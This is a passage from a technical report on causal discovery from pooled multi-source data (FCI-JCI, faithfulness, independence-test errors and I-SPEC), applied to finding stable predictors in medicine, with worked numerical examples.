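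The orientation rules are then applied to these arrowheads to orient more edges. One rule uses the same argument as the reagent example. C has an edge into X, C and Y are not adjacent, and X is not a collider between them, so X → Y. Applying the same rule to X, Y and W gives Y → W.

A second rule settles the edge between B and W. Because B was in the set that separated X from W, it is not a collider between them, and at least one of its two edges has a tail at B. If it is the edge to W, then B causes W. If it is the edge to X, then B causes X, which causes Y, which causes W. B is a cause of W either way, so B → W. The finished PAG is

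C o→ X ←o B, with X → Y → W and B → W.

Here FCI oriented nearly everything without background knowledge because it could start from the two colliders. The chain C → X → Y → W has no colliders, so FCI returns C o–o X o–o Y o–o W, with every endpoint undetermined.

Mooij and colleagues' FCI-JCI adapts FCI to use the JCI assumptions. Under the first assumption, it puts an arrowhead at the system variable on every edge between a context variable and a system variable. Adding the second assumption turns these edges into arrows from the context variable. With the third, it keeps all edges between context variables and makes them bidirected. The orientation rules stay the same. In the chain, the arrowhead at X is enough for the first rule to orient X → Y, and then Y → W.

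FCI-JCI is sound with the first assumption, the first two or all three, meaning that every tail and arrowhead it draws is right if the independences it uses are correct. *Constraint-Based Causal Discovery using Partial Ancestral Graphs in the presence of Cycles* cites a proof that with all three it is also complete, so a circle remains only where the data and the assumptions do not determine the mark. If we impose only the first assumption, the output may contain circles that a better algorithm could resolve. These extra circles might make us overlook a stable predictor, but they cannot make us mistake an unstable predictor for a stable one.

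### Learning which mechanisms shift

The algorithm learned from the data that the new reagent acts on the reading and not on the dose, just as it learned the other edges, because X separates C from Y. Much of the literature uses the term "intervention targets" for the variables on which a context acts. In this report, they are the shift set, or at least the part of it that varies among the sources.

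If a context variable and a system variable have no edge between them in the PAG, the context does not act on the system variable directly. An edge, however, does not prove a direct effect. Suppose the patient's muscle mass, which nobody recorded, affects both the creatinine reading and the dose Y. Then the reagent C and Y are dependent whatever we condition on (the last row of the table of four relations), and the PAG contains C → Y even though the reagent has no direct effect on the dose. Under all three assumptions, we can be sure that C → Y is a direct effect if, for every other variable K that C points to and that might cause Y, the edge K → Y would be visible. Whether the effect is direct makes little difference for prediction, because no set of measured variables separates C and Y if they are adjacent in the PAG.

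Because FCI-JCI is complete, we also know what remains undetermined when the shift set is unknown. Two graphs that satisfy all three assumptions give the same FCI-JCI output exactly when they imply the same independences in the pooled data. The output therefore represents the whole equivalence class, whether the contexts replace mechanisms completely or only modify them.

Contexts are most informative when each changes only a few mechanisms. Suppose X causes Y, there is no hidden common cause, and only the mechanism of X shifts. If we factor the joint distribution as P(X) · P(Y | X), one factor changes between contexts. If we factor it as P(Y) · P(X | Y), both generally do. Choosing the direction with fewer changes gives X → Y, and methods based on sparse mechanism shifts extend this comparison to larger graphs. The comparison fails if both mechanisms shift, because both factors then change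 in either direction. It can also give the wrong answer when there is a hidden common cause. If X and Y share a hidden cause, neither causes the other (X ↔ Y), and the context acts on X, then only P(X | Y) changes in the second factorization, so the method selects Y → X. FCI-JCI would conclude only that X does not cause Y.

Ni's (2026) review, *Causal Discovery beyond Conditional Independence*, treats JCI as one of several ways to learn from multiple environments. These methods all specify what changes between environments and what stays the same. Ni notes that when the shift set is unknown, a method needs some assumption that lets it tell a shifted mechanism from a change in selection or confounding.

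BACKSHIFT, one of the methods Ni describes, assumes a linear system in which the environments add random shifts to the variables, while the coefficients and the confounding stay fixed. This can settle even the last row of the table. Let Y = 2X + u, where a hidden common cause gives u and X a covariance of 0.5. The variance of X is 1 in one environment and 4 in another:

| | Variance of X | Covariance of X and Y | Regression slope |
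|---|---|---|---|
| Environment 1 | 1 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Environment 2 | 4 | 8.5 | 2.125 |
| Difference | 3 | 6 | |

The hidden cause contributes 0.5 to the covariance in both environments, so it cancels when we subtract, and 6/3 recovers the true coefficient of 2. If the direction of the effect is also unknown, recovering the coefficient takes more environments, with different patterns of shifts. P(Y | X) is still unstable, as the two slopes show. But if we predict Y by 2X, the error is u, which has the same variance in both environments. By assuming linearity, we get a predictor with a stable error, which we could not get from independences alone, though its error is not the lowest possible in either environment. If the confounding changed between hospitals, the subtraction would no longer remove it.

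### Tests on simulated and real data

Mooij and colleagues tested JCI on random linear systems with Gaussian noise. Most of the small systems had four system variables and two context variables, with 500 samples per context. Each possible arrow between two system variables was present with probability 0.5, as was a hidden common cause for each pair. Each context acted on a different, randomly chosen variable. They compared JCI with three simpler ways of using the data: taking only the baseline context, pooling everything without context columns, and testing within each context and then combining the results.

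When the contexts changed the causal mechanisms, the three simpler approaches were not much better than guessing at identifying which variables cause which. Nearly all the causal relations that JCI reported with most confidence were real. These results come from an exact search, which looks for the graph that conflicts least with all the test results and becomes extremely slow at around seven variables. FCI-JCI is less accurate but much faster. On larger problems, with 11 system variables and nine context variables, it found a considerable share of the true causal relations with almost no false positives.

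Most of the improvement came from adding the context columns to the pooled table, even when the algorithm was given no information about them. The first assumption improved the graph of the system variables only slightly. The second improved it little or not at all, but helped considerably in learning which variables each context affects. On the larger systems, the simple LCD pattern was about as precise as FCI-JCI at detecting causes.

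The simulations suited JCI. All three assumptions held, the shifts were sparse by design, and the tests matched the linear Gaussian data. In the small systems, another method outperformed JCI when each intervention cut a known variable off from its usual causes, as the other method assumes. When the contexts only shifted mechanisms, the other method did poorly at nearly everything.

For a test on real data, Mooij and colleagues used a well-known dataset that Sachs and colleagues published in 2005. It contains measurements of 11 proteins and other signaling molecules in single human immune cells treated with various chemicals. Mooij and colleagues used eight of the 14 experimental conditions, totaling 6,564 cells. Two of these conditions left out the chemicals that activate the cells in the other six. This made one context variable a function of two others, so the researchers merged the three,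 which left six context variables. They gave the algorithm no information about what any of the chemicals does.

With all three assumptions, FCI-JCI oriented most of the edges, and the graph resembled the network that biologists had proposed, though some edges seemed to be reversed. It looked much better than the graphs that FCI produced without context variables. But the graphs from the various JCI methods differed considerably, more than those from methods that use knowledge of what the chemicals do. The biologists' network is also disputed, so we cannot use this dataset to tell which method is most accurate. The reversed edges matter because P(Y | X) can stay the same when X shifts if X causes Y, but not if Y causes X.

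The second assumption may also fail in this experiment. Although the experimenters stirred the cells and divided them into batches essentially at random, different assistants may have handled different batches, or done so at different times of day. If so, an arrow from a context to a protein may reflect the handling rather than the chemical.

### Feedback loops

So far, the graphs have had no cycles, but pooling can create them. In an example from Mooij and colleagues, a car's engine drives the wheels when going uphill, and the wheels drive the engine when going downhill. Each context has an acyclic graph, but a graph that covers both has arrows in both directions. Medicine also has loops within a single context, as when a drug strains the kidneys and the doctor lowers the dose in response.

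FCI was not designed for cycles, yet in the simulations it did surprisingly well on systems that had them. *Constraint-Based Causal Discovery using Partial Ancestral Graphs in the presence of Cycles* partly explains why. It proves that FCI and FCI-JCI remain sound for systems with cycles if the equations for any subset of the variables have a unique solution given the rest, and that the completeness results carry over. The algorithms need no changes, so they can handle hundreds or even thousands of variables if the graph is sparse. The earlier algorithm for the same setting could handle only five to seven.

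The proof relies on a modified version of d-separation in which conditioning on the middle variable of a chain or fork blocks the path only if that variable has an arrow along the path to a variable outside its own loop. Faithfulness must hold for this version, which rules out linear systems with loops and systems with only discrete variables, so the theorem does not cover the linear simulations.

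In the PAG, variables in the same loop are all joined by edges with circles at both ends, and any variable outside the loop has the same type of edge to each of them. Two variables that do not fit this pattern cannot share a loop, but we cannot tell from the data whether two that fit it do. We can still read independences off the PAG in the usual way, so the guarantee for a separating set holds with or without loops.

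### Choices for the practitioner

**One context variable or several.** Suppose some source hospitals differ in their reagent and others in their dosing protocol. If we record the reagent and the protocol in separate columns, we can find that the reagent is independent of the dose (Y) given the reading (X) and the protocol. Then X causes Y without confounding, and P(Y | X, protocol) will stay the same when the reagent changes. A single column for the hospital is dependent on both X and Y whatever we condition on, so we can draw neither conclusion from it. Separate columns help only if the reagent and the protocol do not always change together; if they do, we should merge the columns.

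In the simulations, the exact search did better with separate context variables than with a single merged one. LCD did better with the merged variable in the small systems and with separate variables in the large systems. Separate variables also take more computing time. With nine of them, FCI-JCI often tested a large share of the 512 possible subsets of context variables before it found a separating set.

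The independence test should suit the data. Ni recommends partial correlations for Gaussian variables, contingency tables for categorical ones, and kernel methods for nonlinear relationships between continuous ones. Correlation can miss the effect of a context variable. For example, if a new analyser doubles the spread of the readings but leaves their average unchanged, the readings depend on the context but have zero correlation with it. To catch such changes, one can regress the system variable on the conditioning set and compare both the mean and the variance of the residuals across contexts. When the conditioning set includes a context variable, Mooij and colleagues run the test separately at each of its values and combine the p-values. They reject independence at p < 0.01, but note that this threshold should shrink as the sample grows. Even a suitable test sometimes errs, and the orientation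 rules can then spread the mistake to other edges.

**Which background knowledge to impose.** The first assumption is usually easy to defend when someone fixed the contexts before taking the measurements, and it can orient a whole chain of edges. The second is best kept for randomized experiments in which the context columns record everything that differed. In comparisons between hospitals, little is lost by leaving it out, since it hardly improved the graph of the system variables even in simulations where it was true. The third makes sense only alongside the other two, and it mainly saves computing time.

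If patients choose their hospital because of symptoms in the table, even the first assumption is false. One option is to run the algorithm without background knowledge, which still worked well in the simulations. Another is to drop the symptoms that influenced the choice, though the model can then no longer use them as features. The dropped symptoms become hidden common causes of the hospital and the remaining variables. This violates only the second assumption, which we don't need.

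## When to distrust the learned graph

The circles in a PAG mark uncertainty that would remain even with infinite data. A PAG doesn't show uncertainty from sampling error. FCI draws the same arrowhead whether the p-values behind it were 0.009 or one in a trillion.

Missing edges deserve particular suspicion. FCI removes an edge when a test does not detect a dependence. In a small sample, that is weak evidence that there is none. Every separating set relies on the same kind of evidence, namely that no test found a dependence between the outcome and the environment given the features.

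*Conditional Independence Tests for Constraint-Based Causal Discovery* (2026) describes how test errors affect the graph. A test that finds a dependence where there is none leaves a false edge. A test that misses a real dependence removes a true edge, and can also lead to wrong directions for other edges, because the algorithm uses the separating sets to find colliders. A missing edge between the environment and the outcome is more harmful for prediction than a false one, because it can make us trust an unsafe predictor, while a false edge makes us give up a safe one.

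### How one missed dependence reverses an arrow

Suppose two hospitals measure a blood marker (X) that rises with the severity of an infection (Y). Let C be 0 for the first hospital and 1 for the second. The second has slightly sicker patients, and its analyser reads a little high:

- Y = 0.4C + u
- X = Y + 0.5C + v

Here u and v are independent normal noise with variance 1. The true graph has the edges C → Y, C → X and Y → X, so no set of features separates the outcome from the hospital.

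Among patients with the same reading X, average severity is X/2 at the first hospital and X/2 − 0.05 at the second. The difference is small because the reading overstates severity at the second hospital but patients there are also sicker, and the two effects nearly cancel. With 500 patients per hospital, the estimated difference has a standard error of about 0.047, so a test at p < 0.01 fails to detect the difference in about 93% of samples. The other dependences are easy to detect.

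FCI therefore removes the edge between C and Y and records X as their separating set. As in the reagent example, it then orients the remaining edge as X → Y, but here the true direction is Y → X. In the learned graph, X separates the outcome from the hospital, so P(Y | X) looks stable however much the marker's mechanism changes.

Suppose a third hospital has patients like those at the first, but its analyser reads 3 units high. The predictor X/2 overestimates severity by 1.5 on average there, and its expected squared error rises from 0.5 to 2.75. Ignoring the marker and predicting the average severity for everyone would give an expected squared error of about 1.

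The mistake leads to another if we add a fourth variable, vaccination (W), which lowers severity and is equally common at both hospitals. (Let its effect be part of u, so the numbers above still hold.) Vaccination and the marker are independent only if we condition on severity, so FCI infers that Y is not a collider between them. It has already put an arrowhead at Y on the edge from X, so it orients the remaining edge as Y → W, which means that severe infection causes vaccination.

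Cornia and Mooij (2014), in *Type-II Errors of Independence Tests Can Lead to Arbitrarily Large Errors*, study a similarly small case with three variables and a single conditional independence test, and show that one missed dependence can make the estimated causal effect wrong by any amount. In the simulations of *Causal Discovery from Changes* (2013), tests for changed variables raised false alarms at about the chosen significance level, but they could miss many real changes if the shift was small or the level strict.

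### Cancellation and near-cancellation

If the second analyser read 0.4 too high instead of 0.5, the two effects would cancel exactly. Faithfulness would fail, and no sample could reveal the edge between the hospital and the outcome. In general, the effects in this three-variable graph cancel when the direct effect of C on Y equals the effect of C on X times the effect of Y on X (Uhler, Raskutti and colleagues, 2012, *Geometry of the faithfulness assumption in causal inference*).

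The usual defense of faithfulness is that exact cancellation is a coincidence. If nature draws the coefficients from any continuous distribution, it has probability zero. *Strong Faithfulness and Uniform Consistency in Causal Inference* (2012) calls this perhaps the most powerful argument for the assumption. (It is less convincing where people cancel effects on purpose, as when a doctor adjusts a dose until the patient's blood pressure is normal.)

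But near-cancellation has positive probability, and in a finite sample it can hide a dependence just as exact cancellation does. If the analyser reads 0.5 too high, we would need about 13,000 patients to detect the missed dependence 90% of the time. With a bias of 0.41, we would need about 1.3 million. For any sample size, some biases are so close to 0.4 that the test will usually miss the dependence.

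This is why causal discovery is not uniformly consistent under plain faithfulness. For any fixed distribution that satisfies the assumption, a good algorithm finds the right equivalence class once the sample is large enough. Uniform consistency would require a single sample size that suffices for all such distributions. *A Uniformly Consistent Estimator of Causal Effects under the k-Triangle-Faithfulness Assumption* (Spirtes and Zhang, 2014) recounts the 2003 proof by James Robins and colleagues that no method has such a sample size. Assuming no hidden common causes does not help, since the three-variable example has none.

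A stronger assumption, λ-strong-faithfulness, restores the guarantee of uniformly consistent discovery. A linear Gaussian distribution satisfies it if every dependence that the graph implies has a partial correlation larger than λ in absolute value. Any positive λ is enough. To find out how often the assumption holds, Uhler and colleagues generated random graphs with coefficients drawn uniformly between −1 and 1, and they derived lower bounds on the failure rate for graphs of particular shapes. The table shows how often the assumption fails with ten variables; the last three rows come from putting ten variables into their formulas for the bounds.

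| Graph | λ = 0.1 | λ = 0.01 | λ = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random, two neighbors per variable on average | nearly 100% | about 90% | about 70% |
| Tree | at least 61% | at least 8% | at least 0.9% |
| Single ring (ignoring arrow directions) | at least 99% | at least 37% | at least 4% |
| One variable affects another through eight others | over 99% | over 99% | at least 64% |

A test at p < 0.01 needs about 66,000 rows to have an even chance of detecting a partial correlation of 0.01. The last row is a concern for anyone pooling hospital data, because a context that changes eight measurements, each of which affects the outcome, has this structure. Each extra path between two variables adds another way for effects to cancel. Larger coefficients help a lot in trees but hardly at all in the last row's graphs.

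Ten variables give 45 pairs with 256 possible conditioning sets each, and a graph counts as a failure if even one of the implied dependences is too weak, so these figures do not mean that 90% of learned arrows are wrong. The calculations also assume equal noise variances and uniformly distributed coefficients. Even so, Uhler and colleagues found that the failure rate fell only slightly when they counted just the dependences between adjacent variables, with conditioning sets of limited size. We can't realistically expect every edge in a graph of this size to be right, but a stable predictor needs only one separation, so we should focus on checking that one.

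### What no independence test can guarantee

A test can also go wrong because it does not suit the data. Suppose readings (X) and illness severity (Y) are both higher in the very young and the very old, with X = Z² + noise and Y = Z² + noise, where Z is standardized age, and Z and the two noise terms are independent standard normals. X and Y are independent given Z. But a straight line fitted to either U-shaped curve has slope zero, so adjusting linearly for age removes none of the correlation, and the partial correlation is 2/3. A partial correlation test will report a false edge, and more data will only strengthen the apparent evidence for it.

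Flexible regressions solve that problem, but the choice of test on the residuals also matters. *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure* (Shah and Peters, 2018) gives an example in which Z affects only the spread of X and Y. X and Y are independent given Z, but their large residuals tend to occur together, so a test for any dependence between the residuals wrongly rejects conditional independence.

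Their own proposal, the generalised covariance measure, tests only whether the residuals from two regressions have zero covariance. To control false positives, it mainly requires the regressions to predict well enough that the product of their mean squared errors shrinks faster than 1/n. However, it can miss other forms of dependence. When used to compare hospitals, it can detect a change in the average outcome given the features, but it will miss a change in the variance alone.

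The same paper proves that no conditional independence test works for every distribution. If a test's false positive rate is at most 5% for all continuous distributions in which X and Y are independent given Z, then its chance of detecting any dependence is also at most 5%, however large the sample. For any distribution with a dependence, there is another that produces almost identical samples but encodes information about X in the far decimal places of Z, so that X and Y are independent given the exact value of Z. A test cannot tell the two distributions apart, so it must reject equally often in both.

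The result holds even if one of the two variables is a hospital label, so it applies to tests of whether P(Y | Z) is the same in two hospitals. But it requires Z to be continuous. If Z takes only a few values, as blood group does, we can avoid the problem by testing within each group.

Most tests used in practice have a weaker guarantee: for each distribution without a dependence, the false positive rate approaches 5% as the sample grows. *Conditional Independence Is Not (Quite) Pointwise Testable* (Sutherland, 2026) proves that no such test can also have power approaching 100% against every dependence. However, the paper constructs one that has some power against every dependence, and whose power approaches 100% for dependences above a threshold chosen by the user. For a dependence half as strong as the threshold, the power approaches 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.5, or about 53%.

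A useful conditional independence test has to assume something about the data. *Local permutation tests for conditional independence* (2026) lists the main options: a parametric model, a known distribution of one variable given the conditioning set, restrictions on the shape of that distribution, or smoothness. Smoothness is often a reasonable assumption in medicine, where patients with creatinine readings of 120.1 and 120.2 should have nearly the same prognosis.

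### What the remedies guarantee

**Bootstrap stability.** We draw new samples of patients with replacement within each hospital, rerun the search on each sample, and count how often an edge appears. This exposes edges that depend on a handful of patients, but a high count doesn't guarantee that the edge is correct. In the three-variable example, if the estimated difference between the hospitals equals the true difference of 0.05, the search will return the false arrow X → Y in about 93% of the resamples.

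*Confidence Sets for Causal Orderings* (Wang, Kolar and Drton, 2023) gives a method for finding all the orderings of the variables, from causes to effects, that the data do not rule out. For each candidate ordering, the method regresses every variable on those before it. If the ordering is correct, the residuals are independent of the earlier variables, so the method tests for this independence using a bootstrap. In large samples, any given correct ordering has at least a 95% chance of being in the 95% confidence set.

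The method kept more than 10,000 of the 479 million possible orderings, about 1 in 45,000, when applied to daily stock returns for 12 industries. Utilities came first in all of them. A standard algorithm's single best ordering put manufacturing before chemicals, which would mean that chemicals have no effect on manufacturing. The 90% confidence set for that effect contains zero, but also the ranges 0.27 to 0.41 and 0.98 to 1.09.

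The method assumes that there are no feedback loops or hidden common causes and that each variable is a function of its causes plus independent noise. If no ordering fits, the set is empty, which indicates that these assumptions are wrong. The method can handle about 20 variables. With linear relationships and Gaussian noise, the set remains valid but rules out almost no orderings. In the infection example, the set would normally include orderings with severity before the marker and orderings with the marker before severity, correctly leaving their order undecided.

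For Gaussian data, *On inferential equivalence classes of causal models* (2026) describes a simpler confidence set, which contains all the models that a likelihood-ratio test does not reject. In the example, it would usually contain both the false chain C → X → Y and the true graph, which has an edge between every pair and so fits any covariances. FCI reports only the chain because it removes every edge it can. To use the confidence set for prediction, we would accept a separating set only if it works in every model in the confidence set.

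Using the same data to choose a graph and estimate its effects makes the estimates look too certain. In *Valid Inference After Causal Discovery*, Gradu, Zrnic and colleagues (2022) simulated unrelated variables, learned a graph, and computed an ordinary 95% confidence interval for the effect along a randomly chosen edge. With ten variables, the intervals missed the true effect of zero more than 5% of the time, even with 10,000 samples, because the search had picked edges whose estimates happened to be large.

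Gradu and colleagues add random noise to the scores that the search uses to compare graphs, so that no single patient has much influence on which graph is chosen. They can then calculate how much wider the intervals must be. *Post-selection inference for causal effects after causal discovery* (2024) develops a method for searches that use independence tests. But Gradu and colleagues' intervals cover the effect as the learned graph defines it, whether or not that graph is right. In the infection example, the intervals would be accurate for the slope of the regression of severity on the marker but would not reveal that the arrow is backwards.

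We use the data twice in the same way when we choose a separating set because it passed a test and then cite that test as evidence. The simple solution is to learn the graph on some of the patients and test the chosen set on the others. This leaves less data for each step, and Gradu and colleagues found that their method learned better graphs than splitting the data did as the number of variables grew.

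**Searches that resolve conflicts.** FCI acts on each test result as it comes. The exact search from the simulations of Mooij and colleagues weighs all the results against one another and gives stronger evidence more weight. This limits the damage from a single error when other tests contradict it. In the infection example with only three variables, no other test contradicts the error, because the false chain agrees with every test result. Once we add vaccination, the false graph implies that vaccination rates differ between the hospitals, but the data show no difference. The search must weigh this conflict against the missed dependence, and may still choose the wrong graph.

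A less demanding option is a conservative version of the standard algorithm, which leaves a possible collider unmarked when separating sets conflict on whether it is one. Uhler and colleagues note that the arrows this version draws are correct as long as no true edge is missing from the learned graph. In the infection example a true edge is missing, so the arrows may be wrong.

### Warning signs

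Several checks take little more than rerunning the search:

- Two parts of the graph require opposite directions for the same edge. Some software then draws an arrowhead at both ends, which is easy to mistake for a hidden common cause.
- The graph changes when we shuffle the columns. Ni notes that the order of the variables can affect the result in finite samples, and versions of the algorithms that avoid this exist.
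- The edges around the outcome change as the significance level moves from 0.001 to 0.1. A looser level is the safer choice for tests between the context and the outcome, since there a missed dependence costs more than a false alarm. It is no cure, however: at 0.1, the test in the infection example still misses the dependence about 72% of the time.
- The graph implies a dependence that the data do not show, like the one between hospital and vaccination.
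- A context variable is adjacent to nearly everything. The hospitals may really differ in every mechanism, but the cause may also be a test that does not suit the data, a hidden influence on which patients go where, or a single hospital column that lumps several changes together.
- A context variable is adjacent to almost nothing, although the hospitals are known to differ. The sample is then probably too small to detect the shifts, and the separating sets mean little.

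It also helps to check the size of the estimated difference between environments and its confidence interval, not just whether the test rejected. A wide interval around zero means that we don't know whether the predictor is stable even among the sources. In the infection example the interval is fairly narrow, roughly −0.14 to 0.04, because P(Y | X) is almost the same in both hospitals. The predictor could still fail in a target where the two shifts no longer cancel, and it would take a much larger sample from the same two hospitals to reveal the problem. A doctor could spot it much sooner, because in the learned graph a blood marker causes the infection it is supposed to detect.

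## Finding predictors that are stable in every graph of the class

A PAG that passes these checks still represents many graphs, and a predictor that is stable in one of them may be unstable in another. Subbaswamy and Saria therefore accept P(Y | Z) only if Z separates Y from the environment in every graph of the class. If the PAG is right, the true graph is in the class, so the predictor is stable in it. We call such a predictor certified.

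Given a shift set, each feature set gets one of three verdicts:

- **Stable in every member.** The set is certified.
- **Stable in no member.** We can discard the set, because it fails whatever the true graph turns out to be.
- **Stable in some members.** The set is not certified, but further knowledge of the graph could decide the matter either way.

Counting the graphs on each side would not help with the third verdict. All the graphs in the class imply the same independences, so the data give no reason to prefer one to another.

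Whether an undirected edge matters depends on what shifts. *Causal Reasoning with Ancestral Graphs* (Zhang, 2008) gives an example with two equivalent graphs, A → B → C and A ← B → C. If someone sets B from outside, C still follows P(C | B) under both graphs. But if someone sets A, B follows P(B | A) under the first graph and keeps its distribution P(B) under the second.

### The five-variable example without its graph

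In the example from Kostin and colleagues, we knew that X₁ and X₂ cause Y, which causes X₃ and X₄. Now suppose we have only data from one source, and hidden common causes are possible. X₁ and X₂ are independent but become dependent given Y, so both of their edges have arrowheads at Y. Given Y, they are independent of X₃ and X₄, so Y causes both of these. The PAG is

X₁ o→ Y ←o X₂, with Y → X₃ and Y → X₄.

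The arrows out of Y are visible, because X₁ has an edge into Y and none to X₃ or X₄. The circles mean that X₁ and X₂ may each cause Y, share a hidden cause with it, or both.

**Only X₃ shifts.** In every member, X₃ is an effect of Y and has no effects among the measured variables. Leaving it out keeps the path E → X₃ ← Y blocked, so the set {X₁, X₂, X₄} is certified even though we don't know whether X₁ and X₂ are causes of Y. All eight sets that omit X₃ are stable in every member, and adding X₃ to any of them makes it unstable in every member.

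If only X₁ shifts, no feature set is certified as stable across the class, because each of the 16 sets is stable in some graphs and unstable in others. If X₁ and Y share a hidden cause, X₁ is a collider between E and Y, and conditioning on it makes the prediction unstable. If X₁ causes Y, omitting it makes the prediction unstable because the path E → X₁ → Y stays open.

Two models that generate exactly the same source data show what is at stake. In the first, as before, Y = X₁ + X₂ + U_Y. In the second, there is a hidden variable H with mean 0 and variance 1, and

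X₁ = H + m₁ and Y = H + X₂ + U_Y.

Here X₁ is a gauge that reads H. In the source m₁ is 0, so X₁ equals H and the two models agree. In the target, let m₁ be t. We can work out the expected squared errors of two predictors fitted in the source:

| Features used | X₁ causes Y | X₁ only reads a hidden cause of Y |
|---|---|---|
| X₁, X₂, X₄ | 1/2 | 1/2 + t²/4 |
| X₂, X₄ | 2/3 + t²/9 | 2/3 |

Each predictor is safe in one model and can be arbitrarily bad in the other, and no amount of source data of this kind can distinguish the two models. Both predictors fail if X₁ causes Y and also shares a hidden cause with Y.

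There are two ways out. One is to find source data in which a context acted on X₁ alone. If X₁ causes Y without confounding, the edge then becomes a visible arrow, as it did between the creatinine reading and the dose. The other is to assume that there are no hidden common causes, in which case X₁ o→ Y can only mean X₁ → Y. The table counts the feature sets that get each verdict:

| What we know | Shift set | Stable in all | In some | In none |
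|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAG from one source | X₃ | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| PAG from one source | X₁ | 0 | 16 | 0 |
| PAG from one source | X₁, X₂, X₃ | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| PAG with a context acting on X₁ | X₁, X₃ | 4 | 0 | 12 |
| PAG with a context acting on X₁ | X₁, X₂, X₃ | 0 | 4 | 12 |
| No hidden common causes | X₁, X₂, X₃ | 2 | 0 | 14 |

The shift set in the original example was {X₁, X₂, X₃}. To certify that {X₁, X₂, X₄} is stable under these shifts, we need either contexts that act on both X₁ and X₂ or the assumption that there are no hidden common causes. Kostin and colleagues point out that, with that assumption and a known graph, the best feature set contains every feature except the direct effects of Y whose mechanisms shift and the descendants of those effects.

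The orientations that matter most are those at the shifted variables, on the paths that lead to Y. The circles at X₁ and X₂ were harmless as long as X₁ and X₂ did not shift. Marks further along a path can matter too, for example if they leave open whether a shifted variable affects a feature that we condition on. It therefore makes sense to specify the shift before asking which circles leave a predictor's stability undecided. A hospital that is about to replace its blood analyser should look for records from the last time it did so, and needn't orient the edges between the patient's age and chronic diseases.

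### The invariance specification

I-SPEC, Subbaswamy and Saria's method, is named after its central object, the invariance specification, which pairs a PAG with a declared shift set. The specification represents a collection of selection diagrams, one for each graph in the class. In each diagram, an environment node points to the declared variables.

Subbaswamy and Saria warn that adding the environment node to the PAG would produce a graph that is not a PAG, and that the node could not be used to determine which edges are visible. This is because FCI leaves out the edge between a measured context and Y only when it has found a set of variables that makes them independent, whereas a user who leaves out the edge between the environment node and Y has only declared that Y's mechanism will not change.

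Suppose the PAG contains an arrow X → Y that is not visible, and we add E → X by hand. E has an edge into X and none to Y, so the usual rule would classify X → Y as visible, and we would have ruled out a hidden common cause without any evidence. In the earlier case where the patient's muscle mass influenced both the creatinine reading and the dose, we would have had a warning from a real context column, because the hidden cause produced an edge between the context and the dose.

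*Complete Causal Identification from Ancestral Graphs under Selection Bias* shows how to add similar nodes to a PAG safely. Each node records whether a variable follows its usual mechanism or someone has set it from outside. The paper transforms the PAG, changes the rule for reading independences off it, and proves that an independence holds in the enlarged graph exactly when it holds in every graph the PAG represents.

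I-SPEC goes from data to a predictor as follows:

1. Pool the source datasets, add a column for the environment, and learn a PAG with FCI, specifying that no feature causes the environment.
2. Declare the shift set, M. The PAG offers suggestions, since every variable that the environment may directly affect is a candidate.
3. Go through all subsets Z of the features. For each one, check whether P(Y | Z) is stable in every member of the class. If it is, add it to a list.
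4. If it is not, try to find a formula for the distribution of Y under a hypothetical intervention on M. If there is one, add it to the list.
5. Fit every predictor on the list and return the one that does best on held-out source data.

Steps 3 and 4 rest on two separate results about PAGs.

### Zhang's test for feature sets

Checking every graph in the class one by one is not an option, because the number of graphs can grow exponentially with the number of variables. Zhang found a criterion that works on the PAG directly. It covers interventions that give a variable a new distribution as well as those that fix its value. Consider each shifted variable V in turn, and look at the paths between V and Y that are open given the features in Z other than V:

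| Position of V | Condition for stability |
|---|---|
| V is in Z | Every open path leaves V by a visible arrow |
| V is not in Z but may be an ancestor of a feature in Z | There is no open path |
| V is not in Z and is not an ancestor of anything in Z | Every open path has an arrowhead at V |

We need to consider only those paths on which the PAG determines, for every variable in between, whether it is a collider.

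The conditions arise because the environment's arrow also points into V. V is therefore a collider on any path from Y that enters it through an arrowhead, and conditioning on V connects Y to the environment along that path. Conditioning on V blocks paths that leave it by a tail. If we do not condition on V or on anything it may affect, paths that enter V are blocked, but paths that leave it carry the shift to Y. If we condition on a possible effect of V but not on V itself, neither type of path is safe.

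In the five-variable example, X₃ falls under the third row when we leave it out. It passes because its edge from Y has an arrowhead at X₃. X₁ fails in every row because its edge to Y is not a visible arrow, forms an open path, and has a circle at X₁ where the third row requires an arrowhead.

The word "visible" in the first row matters because predicting Y from its parents in the learned graph can fail under distribution shift. *Causal invariance in graphical models with latent variables* (Borriero, Marchetti and colleagues, 2026) studies the structure of the muscle-mass example, in which C affects X, X affects Y, and a hidden variable affects both X and Y. In the corresponding MAG, C and X are both parents of Y, yet Borriero and colleagues prove that P(Y | X, C) is not invariant across environments. The equation that generates Y from X and its noise stays the same. But because the noise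 is correlated with X, regressing Y on X does not recover this equation, and the regression changes when the mechanism of X does.

Zhang's criterion is sound and complete, meaning that P(Y | Z) passes if and only if it is invariant in every member of the class. Subbaswamy and Saria conclude that, given the right PAG and faithfulness, I-SPEC finds every stable feature set that methods testing invariance across datasets could find. They also show that one can run the test on an ordinary MAG. For each shifted variable, it is enough to pick one member of the class that adds no arrowheads at that variable, delete certain edges, and check for separation with standard software.

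### Removing a mechanism instead of a feature

Sometimes no useful feature set is stable even though the features contain stable information. In the earlier example of diagnosing lung cancer from chest pain and aspirin use, where nobody recorded smoking and the prescribing policy differed between hospitals, the only stable feature set was the empty one. But the way cancer and aspirin affect pain is the same in every hospital, and a good diagnosis could use that.

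Subbaswamy and colleagues do so by predicting from an interventional distribution. do(A) means that someone sets A from outside, which removes A's mechanism and deletes all arrows into A from the graph. P(Y | C, do(A)) is the distribution of the outcome Y, given C, in this altered system. Nobody has to carry out the intervention, because we only imagine, for each patient, that someone had set aspirin use to its observed value. Since the altered system has no prescribing policy, the distribution cannot depend on one.

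If we know the graph, we can calculate this distribution from ordinary data:

P(Y | C, do(A)) ∝ P(Y) · P(C | Y, A).

The sign ∝ means that we compute the right-hand side for each value of Y, then rescale so the probabilities add up to one. By Bayes' rule, the usual prediction P(Y | C, A) has a third factor, P(A | Y), the rate of aspirin use among patients with and without cancer. This is the factor that varies with the prescribing policy, and the interventional distribution leaves it out.

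Suppose 10% of a clinic's patients have lung cancer. Among patients with cancer, 80% have chest pain if they have not taken aspirin and 50% if they have. Among those without cancer, the figures are 20% and 5%. A patient who has pain despite taking aspirin then has a (0.10 × 0.50) / (0.10 × 0.50 + 0.90 × 0.05) ≈ 53% chance of cancer. For a patient in pain who has not taken aspirin, the chance is 31%. With the empty feature set, we would predict 10% for both patients.

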